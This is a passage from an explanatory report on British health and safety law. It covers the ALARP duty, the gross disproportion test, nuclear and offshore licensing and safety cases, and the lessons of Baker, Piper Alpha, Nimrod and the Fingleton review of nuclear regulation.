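Lord Mance's criticism was not part of the decision. The employers won because the majority held that "safe" means safe by the standards of the time, so the court did not need to decide what was reasonably practicable. Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before Lord Mance's remark but not the remark itself, and he quoted Tucker's statement that cost counts for less as risk increases. ONR's 2025 guide still gives gross disproportion as the usual test, but the criticism has had influence. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports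 that a government taskforce proposed replacing the test with one of proportionality in November 2025. Nail's law firm had argued for the change.

### How a noise limit became the standard

The facts of Baker matter at least as much as Lord Mance's remark, because they are an example of what the ceiling-as-floor critique predicts. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice with a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. The code described its limits as "maximum acceptable levels and not as desirable levels", and warned that they would not remove all risk of hearing loss.

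The trial judge found that the industry, HSE and factory inspectors nevertheless all regarded 90 decibels as "the touchstone of reasonable standards". When an inspector measured 89 decibels at the hosiery maker Pretty Polly in 1975, he recommended no action. The company's files contained a 1977 paper from an insurer's risk-management firm that advised treating 90 decibels "as a ceiling rather than a safe level". A 1982 company memorandum put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 21 per cent for workers exposed to 90 decibels and 10 per cent for those exposed to 85.

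The majority held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But Pretty Polly and the textile group Courtaulds were liable from 1985, because by 1983 they understood the risk below 90 decibels well enough to act on it. This result is awkward because a company that investigated the danger below the limit became liable five years earlier than one that did not.

Lord Kerr dissented. The code included a warning to employers that noise below 90 decibels could harm some workers, and from 1976 they could use a British Standard to estimate how many. The government had presented the code as a "blueprint for action", and he thought it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". Lord Dyson accepted that an official code is not always a defence, for instance if it has fallen behind the science or if heavy lobbying has lowered its standards. But he thought an expert committee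 had prepared this one carefully.

The case is fairly strong evidence that a legal duty alone does not stop people from treating a maximum as the standard. The Factories Act had imposed such a duty since 1961, though the court heard that there had been few or no prosecutions under the relevant section. The 1974 Act added a broader duty and a new regulator, but inspectors still used the 90-decibel limit as their standard. The duty could make a difference only if somebody asked employers what more they could do below the limit.

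### How an operator decides what else to do

Regulators now expect operators to ask that themselves. The process starts with relevant good practice. ONR says "good" means good enough to make the risk ALARP in similar circumstances, and "relevant" means suited to the case. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved are the strongest evidence of good practice. Published regulatory guidance comes next, followed by national, international and industry standards, and then by unwritten but well-established practice.

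Good practice is a regulatory idea, not a legal requirement, so an operator may choose another method if it protects people equally well. But inspectors treat good practice as the minimum. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, an instruction to inspectors of hazardous installations, also notes that new technology can raise the minimum. ONR expects the operators of old nuclear plants to compare them with current standards, including those introduced after the plants were built. If a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, operators should look for a partial one.

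ONR tells inspectors not to demand best practice, because that goes beyond what the law requires. But if a whole industry settles for the same modest standard, that standard may become its good practice, as happened with noise. Good practice is therefore usually only a starting point where the technology is new or the risk is high.

The operator must then look for further measures. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE reduced this stage to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" ONR wants operators to begin with the safest option and work down. Eliminating a hazard is best, for example by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn. Storing less of a dangerous chemical is next best. Measures to control the hazard come after that, and ONR prefers engineered protection to rules that staff must remember to follow.

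Some measures move risk elsewhere. A factory that keeps less of a chemical on site may need more deliveries by road tanker, which endangers people along the route. HSE requires the operator to subtract that added risk from the benefit, as far as the operator controls it. Where several measures are reasonably practicable, alone or in combination, the operator must adopt all of them.

### Weighing cost against the risk removed

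The operator may reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR regards this mainly as a matter of reasoned argument, and most decisions need no formal cost-benefit analysis. If an operator does one, it may count the price of the measure, the cost of installation and training, and any lost profit. If the work merely extends a planned shutdown, only the extra days count. Any savings from the measure, such as cheaper plant replacement, reduce the cost. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant.

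On the other side is the harm that the measure would prevent, including deaths, injuries and the cost of cleaning up. In 2008 HSE valued each death prevented at about £1.65 million. Inspectors can then compare the two sides with a ratio, which HSE calls the proportion factor:

proportion factor = cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents

No court has fixed the point at which this ratio becomes gross. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry that operators should spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For the public, he suggested about twice the benefit when the risk was low and about ten times when it was high. HSE's instruction to inspectors has a similar scale, with a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region, rising to at least 10 at the limit of tolerability. It leaves the values in between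 to professional judgement.

Suppose a measure would cut each worker's yearly risk of death from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The plant employs 50 people and will run for another 20 years:

deaths prevented = 50 workers × 20 years × 4 in 10,000 = 0.4

At an illustrative £2 million a life, the benefit is worth £800,000. The most that the operator must spend depends on the factor:

| Factor | Where it comes from | Most the operator must spend |
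|---|---|---|
| 1 | HSE's lowest figure, for risks that are close to broadly acceptable | £800,000 |
| 3 | Locke's highest figure for workers | £2.4 million |
| 10 | HSE's minimum at the limit of tolerability | £8 million |

The limit of tolerability is a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and these workers already face half that. The limit alone would therefore not require the operator to spend anything, but the duty requires it to spend at least £800,000 if necessary, and probably a good deal more.

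The size of the factor is open to argument. The plant's risk is half the limit, which is near the top of the tolerable region, so an inspector could argue for a factor well above 3, while the operator could cite Locke's figure for workers. If the operator used a factor of 3 and the inspector used 10, their figures would differ by £5.6 million.

Uncertainty about the risk may matter even more. HSE's instruction warns that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true risks in the example were ten times lower, the measure would prevent only 0.04 deaths, and the operator would not have to spend more than £800,000 on it, even with a disproportion factor of 10. If they were ten times higher, the workers would be in the intolerable region, and the operator would have to act almost regardless of cost.

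This is why ONR does not let an operator rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. The operator also may not use it to excuse poor engineering, or to reject good practice without offering something at least as safe. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst case could kill many people, HSE expects operators to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight.

The duty also becomes less demanding as the risk falls. Once the operator has installed the measure, a second one that halved the remaining risk would prevent 0.05 deaths, worth £100,000. With a factor of 3, the operator would not have to spend more than £300,000 on it. Eventually even a small improvement would cost too much to be justified, and the operator has then met its obligation, at least until its next review.

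### Why an operator may not remove existing protection

An operator could try to use the same calculation to justify removing a measure. Suppose the first measure is in place but will cost £3 million to maintain over the next 20 years, more than the £2.4 million that a factor of 3 would require. Without it, each worker's risk would return to 5 in 10,000, which is still below the limit.

HSE rejects this kind of argument in all but exceptional cases. Its instruction allows operators to relax controls if, for instance, new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or far fewer people are now at risk. Saving money is not a good enough reason when the danger is unchanged, because the legal duty to reduce risk prevents HSE from accepting a much cheaper option that protects people less.

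The rule fits the duty's purpose. Under section 40, the question is whether the employer could reasonably have done more, and an employer can hardly call a measure impracticable when it is already working. The gross disproportion test is also meant to favour safety when the figures are uncertain. Using it to justify removing measures would let operators discard protection based on the same uncertain figures. If every operator did so, risks across an industry could rise back towards the limit.

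Regulators make allowances for time. ONR accepts that maintenance or decommissioning may temporarily raise the risk, provided that the operator controls the increase and does not justify it solely by its short duration. ONR may also let an operator forgo an improvement to an ageing plant if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead.

### The duty in the broadly acceptable region

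ONR confirms in its guide that the legal duty continues in the broadly acceptable region, though inspectors do not usually press for more there. HSE assumed in its guidance for chemical sites that an operator already following good practice need only consider obvious and cheap measures.

An operator could therefore come to treat the top of the broadly acceptable region as good enough, much as the knitting industry treated 90 decibels. The consequences would be far smaller, because for workers that boundary is a thousand times lower than the limit of tolerability. But if the operator ignored a cheap precaution and HSE or ONR prosecuted, the low level of risk would not be a complete defence, and the operator would still have to prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable.

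## How do nuclear and offshore regulators enforce the limit and the duty?

In the knitting industry, the duty to reduce noise below 90 decibels achieved little because nobody asked employers what more they could do. Nuclear and offshore operators must answer that question in writing before they start work and at regular intervals afterwards, and the regulator can stop them if the answer is inadequate.

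### The nuclear site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence from ONR. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that only a corporate body can hold one. The licence holder is the dutyholder, and it cannot pass responsibility for nuclear safety to its designers or contractors. It remains responsible until ONR decides that the radioactivity left on the site gives the most exposed person a chance of death below 1 in a million each year, the top of the broadly acceptable region.

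Every licence has 36 standard conditions, which cover the plant's life from design to decommissioning. They mostly require the company to make adequate arrangements for things such as maintenance or emergencies, and let it propose the arrangements. ONR has wide discretion over what the conditions contain, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Breaking a condition is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or a prison sentence.

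Before granting a licence, ONR examines the company's management and safety culture and the suitability of the site. It doesn't need a full safety case at this point. It prefers to grant the licence early, because the licence conditions then give it some control over design and construction.

A reactor designer can also ask ONR to assess a design early, when changes are easiest to make and before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, but the government expects designers to use it. ONR requires the design to be at least as safe as any comparable plant already operating or under construction, in Britain or abroad. A safer reactor built in another country can therefore raise the standard for the next British one, even if the limit of tolerability stays the same.

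### Permission at each stage

A company with a licence still needs ONR's permission to run a reactor. ONR gives permission in stages as the project moves from construction through commissioning to operation, and at each stage it considers the safety case and inspects the site's readiness. Once the reactor is running, the company needs ONR's consent to restart it after each periodic shutdown. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* says the regulator may later revise or withdraw a consent.

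The safety case is the main evidence for these decisions. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) describes it as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, an operator might claim that a reactor will shut down safely if it loses electrical power. The argument might be that either of two independent systems can shut it down, and the evidence would include test results for both. The case must also state the limits within which staff may run the plant, and the maintenance and training its claims depend on.

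The operator writes the safety case and is responsible for it. ONR warns that the document does not make a plant safe unless staff do what it requires. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance to return safety cases to their original purpose as "practical, operational documents". This suggests some had become paperwork for the regulator, a risk in any system that relies on written demonstrations of safety.

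Inspectors also visit sites to check that operators comply with the licence, and they examine individual safety systems to see whether these match the safety case. They cannot check everything, so they sample, with more attention to plants where the risk is high or the operator's control of it is weak. When they find a shortfall, they can give advice, refuse permission for the next activity or issue an improvement notice, which requires the operator to put the matter right. A prohibition notice stops the activity altogether. ONR can also direct an operator to cease operations, and it prosecutes in the most serious cases in England and Wales. (In Scotland it recommends prosecution to the public prosecutor.)

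Under ONR's enforcement rules, an operator's record can make the response to a breach more severe, but even a good record cannot make it milder. Previous incidents count against the operator, as does deliberately falling below the legal minimum to save money.

### The periodic safety review

Licence Condition 15 requires operators to review safety periodically, so that the regulator can reconsider their permission to operate. Each review covers the plant's operating history, the effects of ageing and advances in safety standards since the previous review. It also covers at least the next ten years, so that the operator can act before the risk becomes intolerable. This matters particularly for a radioactive waste store, which the operator cannot simply switch off and may need years to replace.

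Operators also use the review to compare an old plant with current standards and decide which improvements are reasonably practicable. This applies the duty to reduce risk even to plants that met every requirement when they opened.

An operator that wants to run a plant beyond its planned lifetime needs no separate permission from ONR. It may continue as long as its latest periodic safety review is valid, its safety case is adequate and inspections remain satisfactory, so a weak review is a serious matter. In its annual report in October 2026, ONR called the industry safe and secure overall but said the periodic safety review at Sizewell B needed improvements, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). ONR had also moved the Hartlepool power station into "significantly enhanced regulatory attention" over safety.

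### How ONR turns the regions into numbers

ONR's inspectors compare a plant with nine numerical targets. Each has a Basic Safety Level, which separates the intolerable region from the tolerable one, and a Basic Safety Objective, which separates the tolerable region from the broadly acceptable one. Three targets cover the radiation people receive in normal operation, one covers the faults that the plant's designers must plan for, and five cover the risk from accidents. The table gives the targets that are easiest to compare with HSE's general criteria. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects how much harm radiation does to the body.

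| What the target measures | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly chance that a radiation accident kills a given person (separate targets for people on and off the site) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Yearly chance of a radiation accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

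Only the two Levels marked in the table are legal limits, set by the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. The rest are guidance for inspectors, so an operator doesn't break the law merely by exceeding one. But ONR treats doing so as a strong sign that the operator has not reduced the risk as far as it should.

ONR's Level for accidents with many victims is stricter than HSE's general approach. Under HSE's formula for chemical sites, an accident that kills 100 or more people would be tolerable up to once in 10,000 years. ONR's Level is once in 100,000 years, and its death toll includes people who die of cancer long afterwards.

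Under another target, the tolerable frequency of an accident falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in the dose it gives somebody off the site. At the Level, a plant may have an accident that gives a dose of 0.1 to 1 mSv as often as once a year, and one that gives more than 1,000 mSv no more than once in 10,000 years.

ONR doesn't apply this framework to security. A terrorist or thief is an "intelligent adversary" who plans around the defences, and ONR doesn't think anyone can estimate the risk of an attack numerically the way they can for many accidents. It considers the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and what an attack could do instead. The same difficulty would arise for deliberate misuse of an AI model.

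### Where the figure of 0.02 millisieverts comes from

The objective for public exposure converts HSE's boundary of 1 in a million into a dose. Specialists in radiation protection usually assume that the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). The dose that carries a 1 in a million risk is therefore:

dose = 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv a year

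The same conversion can turn legal dose limits into risks. The legal limit for the public of 1 mSv a year corresponds to about a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of death, which is half HSE's limit of tolerability for the public. For employees who work with radiation, the legal limit of 20 mSv a year corresponds to 1 in 1,000, the same as HSE's limit for workers.

The legal limit for the public is 50 times the objective, and the duty to reduce risk matters most for doses between the two. Suppose a plant gives its most exposed neighbour 0.8 mSv a year, and a filter would halve that dose at modest cost. The plant complies with the limit, but the operator would break the law if it refused to install the filter, unless it could prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

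In a consultation that closed in September 2026, ONR (2026) proposed raising the lower boundary for public exposure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. By the same arithmetic, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000, although the draft principles still give 1 in a million as the general boundary. ONR said it had considered the doses around existing sites and modern designs, and how accurately anyone can measure such small doses. The legal limit would stay at 1 mSv, so the change would narrow the range in which inspectors normally press for improvements.

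### Why an operator may not stop at the objective

The legal duty to reduce risk still applies when a plant meets an objective and its risk is in the broadly acceptable region. For such plants, inspectors check only whether the operator's estimate of the risk is sound. ONR calls this a practical way to use its staff, and "not a green light" for operators to stop considering what else they could reasonably do.

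For new plants, ONR expects good modern engineering to achieve the objectives. But it may accept a plant that misses one if the operator can show that the cost of meeting it would be grossly disproportionate.

The draft principles would rename the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and state that they are not targets for operators. Some operators had presumably been treating them as targets, since the word "objective" suggests one. The new name reflects the levels' purpose, which is to help inspectors decide where to spend their time. ONR intended to publish the new principles by the end of 2026, and to update its risk framework once the government's expert panel had reported.

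### What happens above the limit

If a risk is intolerable, ONR expects the operator to stop running the plant unless there is no safer alternative. To continue above a Level, the operator must show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term, and must have a plan to reduce it as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise ONR considers shutting down the plant or restricting its operations. This flexibility does not apply to the legal dose limits, which the operator must take steps to meet.

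At some sites, shutting down does not bring the risk out of the intolerable region. Britain's early military and civil nuclear programmes left ageing buildings that still contain radioactive waste, and ONR judges that the risk at a number of them is already unacceptable or will become so if nobody acts. Removing the waste may mean cutting into a decaying structure, which temporarily increases the risk. ONR may allow this even if the risk exceeds a Level, because leaving the waste in place would eventually be worse. It may also prefer a simple, quick safety measure to a better one that would delay the work for years.

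For a plant that needs decommissioning, the limit determines how urgently the operator must act. Prohibiting operation would achieve nothing, because the hazard exists whether or not anyone is operating the plant. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) require an operator that is close to or above a Level to explain why it cannot finish decommissioning sooner.

ONR also has discretion below the limit. It may permit an activity even though the operator has not shown that the risk is ALARP, if the shortfall is small or a delay would increase the risk at another site. Inspectors must first decide whether the operator has met its legal duty, and only then consider whether these factors justify permitting the work anyway. Keeping the two judgements separate should prevent inspectors from reinterpreting the duty to fit a convenient decision.

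### Piper Alpha and the end of detailed rules

Offshore oil and gas operators came under a similar system only after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, including two rescuers. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform, run by Occidental Petroleum, restarted a pump that the day shift had taken out of service. They did not know that a safety valve was missing and that only a metal plate covered the opening. Flammable vapour escaped and exploded. The fire then burst a high-pressure gas pipeline, while neighbouring platforms kept producing oil that helped feed the flames. Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block for an evacuation that never came, and most of those who stayed there died from breathing smoke.

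Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. Occidental's permit system should have alerted the night shift to the missing valve, but staff did not follow it properly. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform the month before the disaster, and Cullen found its inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He also thought the existing regulations relied too heavily on prescribing particular solutions. An operator could install the required equipment without working out how a fire might spread or how the crew would escape. Operators had come to treat compliance as a substitute for thinking about the danger, as the ceiling-as-floor critique would predict.

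Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The central one was that the operator of every installation should submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations introduced this requirement in 1992, and by November 1995 HSE had accepted a case for every installation then in operation. New regulations also replaced many detailed rules with goals, such as protecting people from fire and explosion, and left operators to show how they would meet those goals.

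Cullen also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE, which happened in 1991. The department had been responsible for both safety and oil and gas production, so it had a reason to avoid interrupting production. Nuclear regulation had some of the same separation. In 1992 HSE wrote that it could decide whether to license a plant without interference from government departments or the industry, unless a Secretary of State directed it in a specific matter.

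In 2026 the UK government announced that it would give ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. ONR had previously said that it had no legal authority to weigh matters such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". A general objective is much weaker than responsibility for running an oil programme, but it would still give the nuclear regulator an interest in its industry's output, which Cullen had wanted to remove from the offshore regulator.

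### What the offshore regulations require

The current rules are the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. They implement a European directive that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The dutyholder is the operator for a production platform and usually the owner for a mobile drilling rig.

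The dutyholder may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The case must show that the dutyholder has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken suitable measures to control them. It must also show that the management system is adequate, a requirement that is a direct response to the failures on Piper Alpha. Acceptance means that the regulator is satisfied with this demonstration, but the dutyholder remains responsible for safety.

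After acceptance, the dutyholder must follow the procedures in its safety case, and failing to do so is normally an offence. It must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and obtain fresh acceptance before making a material change. It must also appoint independent specialists to verify that critical equipment, such as fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves, is suitable and remains in good condition. These specialists supplement the government's inspectors, who cannot check all the equipment themselves.

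Most of these duties have no numerical limit, but HSE's guidance sets one for the temporary refuge, the protected part of an installation where people can shelter from fire and smoke while they assess the emergency and prepare to leave. The operator states how long the refuge must withstand an accident. Accidents that cause it to fail within that time should not happen more than about once in 1,000 years.

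A platform that operated at this limit for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of losing its refuge. If 100 platforms operated at the limit, one would lose its refuge about every ten years. That would be a poor record for an industry trying to avoid another Piper Alpha, so the limit alone would not be enough. HSE also requires operators to reduce the frequency as far as is reasonably practicable.

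### What enforcement depends on

The nuclear and offshore systems differ in detail, but both rely on six conditions that a prohibition does not supply by itself:

- A named dutyholder. The regulator must know which company has to produce the evidence and whom to prosecute if it is missing. The nuclear licence and the offshore safety case both settle this before operation begins.
- Permission before operation. If the operator has to wait for approval, delay costs it money, so it has a reason to provide good evidence promptly. Without this power, the regulator would have to discover the problem and prove it while the plant was running.
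- Access for inspectors. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, inspectors may enter a workplace, examine equipment and documents, and require people to answer questions. They can therefore compare the safety case with what staff actually do.
- Technical staff. Somebody at the regulator must be able to tell when an operator's argument is wrong. In 1992 HSE had about 4,500 employees, most of them inspectors or technical, scientific and medical experts. Cullen found that a shortage of inspectors had weakened the Department of Energy's work offshore.
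- Penalties. Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences, although a forced shutdown may worry a large operator more. Prosecution is also uncertain, and nobody faced criminal charges over Piper Alpha.
- A stock of good practice. Nuclear inspectors can use standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency and European regulators, as well as experience from similar plants. If a company builds several reactors to one design, ONR may let it use the first as a template without reopening every argument about what is reasonably practicable.

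A government could create the first five of these fairly quickly with legislation and enough money. Good practice takes longer because engineers have to learn which measures work. Without it, the operator and the regulator must argue about each measure from first principles, and the regulator has much less support when it asks for more measures.

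## Has the duty kept operators from treating a limit as good enough?

In British nuclear power, the duty has mostly kept operators from treating a limit as good enough. They have cut radiation doses so far that the main complaint is now that they do too much. The economist John Fingleton, who led a review of nuclear regulation at the Prime Minister's request, argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) that the ALARP principle sometimes requires ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible. The record elsewhere is worse. The knitting industry stopped reducing noise once it reached the limit, and the Royal Air Force lost an aircraft after a safety case had declared the aircraft's risks ALARP.

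Fingleton's evidence calls for some caution. His taskforce had to find ways to build faster and more cheaply without compromising safety, and it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so its members were more likely to notice overspending than neglect. It also did not publish the evidence behind its case studies. But it called the industry's safety record excellent, and ONR's documents confirm one of the taskforce's most important facts.

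### How far below the limits operators have gone

In 2006 the regulator lowered its objectives for radiation dose, which mark the bottom of the tolerable region, because average doses in the industry had been declining. ONR notes that estimates of the risk from radiation "did not change significantly". If operators had treated the legal limits as good enough, doses would have stayed near those limits and the regulator would have had no decline to follow. Better technology may explain part of the decline, but operators still had to pay for it and install it.

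The same change shows how a ratchet can develop. Operators reduce doses, the regulator lowers the objective to match, and operators who aim for the objective reduce doses again. This can continue even if nobody discovers a new danger.

Fingleton's most striking example is the high-efficiency filters that Hitachi-GE added to the ventilation exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area while ONR was assessing the company's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor design. Fingleton calls this an expensive change that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

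If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters saved the most exposed neighbour 0.0001 mSv. A single transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 800 times as much. On the usual assumption that the chance of a fatal cancer rises by 5% per sievert:

reduction in yearly risk = 0.0000001 sieverts × 0.05 per sievert = 1 in 200 million

If 1,000 neighbours received the full benefit for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.0003 deaths, worth about £600 at £2 million a life. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would not have to spend more than £6,000. The filters might be worth more in an accident, but the law would hardly have required them for routine emissions. The gross disproportion test cannot explain why Hitachi-GE went further than its duty.

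Expectations of good practice have risen in a similar way. A new plant and its safety case can set a precedent for the next one, and Fingleton found that operators and inspectors often treat these precedents as compulsory. In the same assessment, some inspectors challenged the position of the reactor's spent fuel pool, citing a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, although the two designs differ fundamentally. The alternatives they raised included a second lifting system, major changes to the building and a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. Some of these would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the argument had already taken much time and money.

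### Operators still aim for a number

ONR intends its objectives to guide inspectors, but Fingleton found that both operators and inspectors treat them as true targets. He partly blames ONR's statement that the objectives "reflect modern standards and expectations".

This is the habit that the ceiling-as-floor critique describes, except that nuclear operators have settled on an objective that, for public exposure, is 50 times lower than the legal limit. Knitting companies and their inspectors settled on the maximum noise level. People in both industries seem to have wanted a figure for deciding when they had done enough, and the nuclear framework provided a much safer one.

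Fingleton thinks the objective for public exposure to radiation, 0.02 mSv a year, is too low. The average person in Britain receives more than 100 times as much, about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where the ground gives off more radon gas, the average is 8.3 mSv.

The comparison is less persuasive than it looks. At the same risk of 5% per sievert, a yearly dose of 2.7 mSv carries about a 1 in 7,400 chance of death, more than HSE would tolerate from an industrial plant. People put up with natural radiation because they can do little about most of it, and accept medical radiation because it helps them. Neither reason shows how much extra radiation a company may impose on its neighbours.

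His comparison with practice abroad is stronger. Radiation specialists plan new facilities around a "dose constraint", a ceiling for one source that leaves a margin below the legal limit. The UK Health Security Agency recommends no more than 0.3 mSv a year for the public, and operators in Canada and Japan typically use between 0.1 and 0.3. For workers, typical constraints range from a few mSv up to 15, whereas ONR's objective is 1 mSv. British operators who aim for ONR's objectives are therefore seeking much lower doses than many operators abroad.

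### Fear of refusal and weak pressure on costs

Companies sometimes pay for safety measures that the law doesn't require. Fingleton found that operators often expect adding a measure to take much less effort than persuading the regulator they don't need it. Some lack the experts to defend a cheaper option, and newcomers worry that arguing will damage their reputation with ONR. Inspectors can also say that a proposal isn't good enough without saying what would be, so designers and suppliers make their own cautious guesses about what ONR wants.

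Operators commonly estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but they rarely calculate whether the reduction is worth the cost. Most of their arguments that a risk is ALARP are qualitative. ONR would not accept a calculation as the whole argument, but an operator with no figures will find it hard to show that a cost is grossly disproportionate.

Operators who argue for more proportionate safety measures can succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did so over earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

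Fingleton also blames weak financial incentives. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies gain little by cutting costs or challenging an excessive demand, and consumers and taxpayers pay the extra cost. This makes it harder to credit the duty with the industry's low doses, because a company with strong competitors would have more reason to look for the cheapest measures the regulator would accept.

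The knitting industry had the same general duty from 1974 and a very different result. But nuclear operators faced inspectors who could refuse permission to operate, and they were under less pressure to save money. Either difference might explain why nuclear operators did not stop at the limit, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Fingleton's account of companies adding measures to avoid an argument suggests that the power to refuse permission matters a great deal, and that companies would resist more if each measure lost them customers.

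Heavy spending on one risk can leave others untouched or make them worse. Each operator's duty covers only the risks it controls, and nobody has a duty to reduce the total across the industry. Delaying safety improvements at a naval dockyard, for example, could affect the safety of vessels at sea. Fingleton extends the argument to climate change. One reactor at Hinkley Point C should generate about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and he estimates that this could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas.

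ONR cannot count that benefit, so Fingleton wants ministers to consider it when they define tolerable risk. But almost any industry can point to benefits for society, and people who live beside a plant might reasonably object if those benefits became a reason to expose them to more risk.

### When a risk was ALARP only on paper

An operator can also claim to have met the duty while a serious danger remains. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave QC led the inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The design flaw had existed for many years.

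The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. It was meant to find hazards of this kind, and it claimed the risks were ALARP. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and gave the ministry the misleading impression that the work was complete. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

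Outside enforcement gave the crew little protection. The ministry operated the aircraft and also regulated its airworthiness. The 1974 Act applies to government departments, but nobody can prosecute them under it. The ministry had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not done the job properly. He recommended an independent regulator for military aviation, and the government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

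Nimrod is strong evidence that asking an operator for an ALARP argument achieves little if nobody competent and independent checks it. It is less informative about systems like ONR's, in which the regulator has its own specialists and can withhold permission. Adding more layers of checking does not necessarily help. In the defence nuclear programme, Fingleton found second and third groups of reviewers going back over technical detail that the first should have settled.

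Civil nuclear safety cases have some of the same weakness. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to Fingleton, says that operators should own their safety cases, rather than have consultancies write them "to tick boxes for regulators". A company could spend heavily on such documents without understanding its plant any better. High spending on safety therefore doesn't prove that a risk is low, and some of the excess spending that Fingleton found may have bought very little protection.

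Robert Melchers, an Australian structural engineer, criticised the principle itself in *On the ALARP approach to risk management* (2001). One of his main concerns was that the public has too little opportunity to scrutinise the criteria and the decisions. This is a serious problem because the duty relies on judgement. Anyone with the right measurements can check whether a plant exceeds a limit of 1 mSv a year, but to check whether a risk is ALARP, an outsider would need to know which measures the operator rejected, what they would have cost and why the regulator agreed. Some of that information may be commercially sensitive or, for a military aircraft, secret.

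### How Britain plans to change the duty

Two of Fingleton's proposals would weaken the duty itself. Under the first, ministers would direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that ONR could set aside.

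The direction would make the bottom boundary an official stopping point in most cases. It would not change the 1974 Act, so an operator that ignored a cheap precaution could still be committing a crime. But ONR would normally bring the prosecution, and it would have instructions to presume that the operator had done enough.

Stopping at a yearly risk of 1 in a million would do little harm if the boundary did not move, but ONR's draft principles would raise the matching dose from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. A plant that gives its most exposed neighbour 0.08 mSv a year can currently expect inspectors to ask what more it could do. If both changes took effect, ONR would presume that the plant could do nothing more.

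Fingleton's second proposal would replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test. ONR and the courts would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it might harm, the difficulty and cost of the measure, and official guidance. They would also consider whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". Fingleton argues that the existing case law is inconsistent and that other countries don't use the gross disproportion test.

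A change to a test of simple proportionality would matter most near the limit of tolerability. An operator there may now have to spend ten times the value of the harm that a measure prevents, and under the new test it might have to spend little more than that value. The change would make little difference at the bottom of the tolerable region, where the multiple is already about 1.

This is an odd remedy for the problem that Fingleton describes. His main examples of waste are measures against tiny risks, and the existing test already allows operators to refuse those measures. Hitachi-GE could have used it to refuse the filters. Clearer guidance, and operators with the expertise to defend a cheaper option, would probably prevent more waste. A weaker test would mainly reduce protection for the people who face the highest risks.

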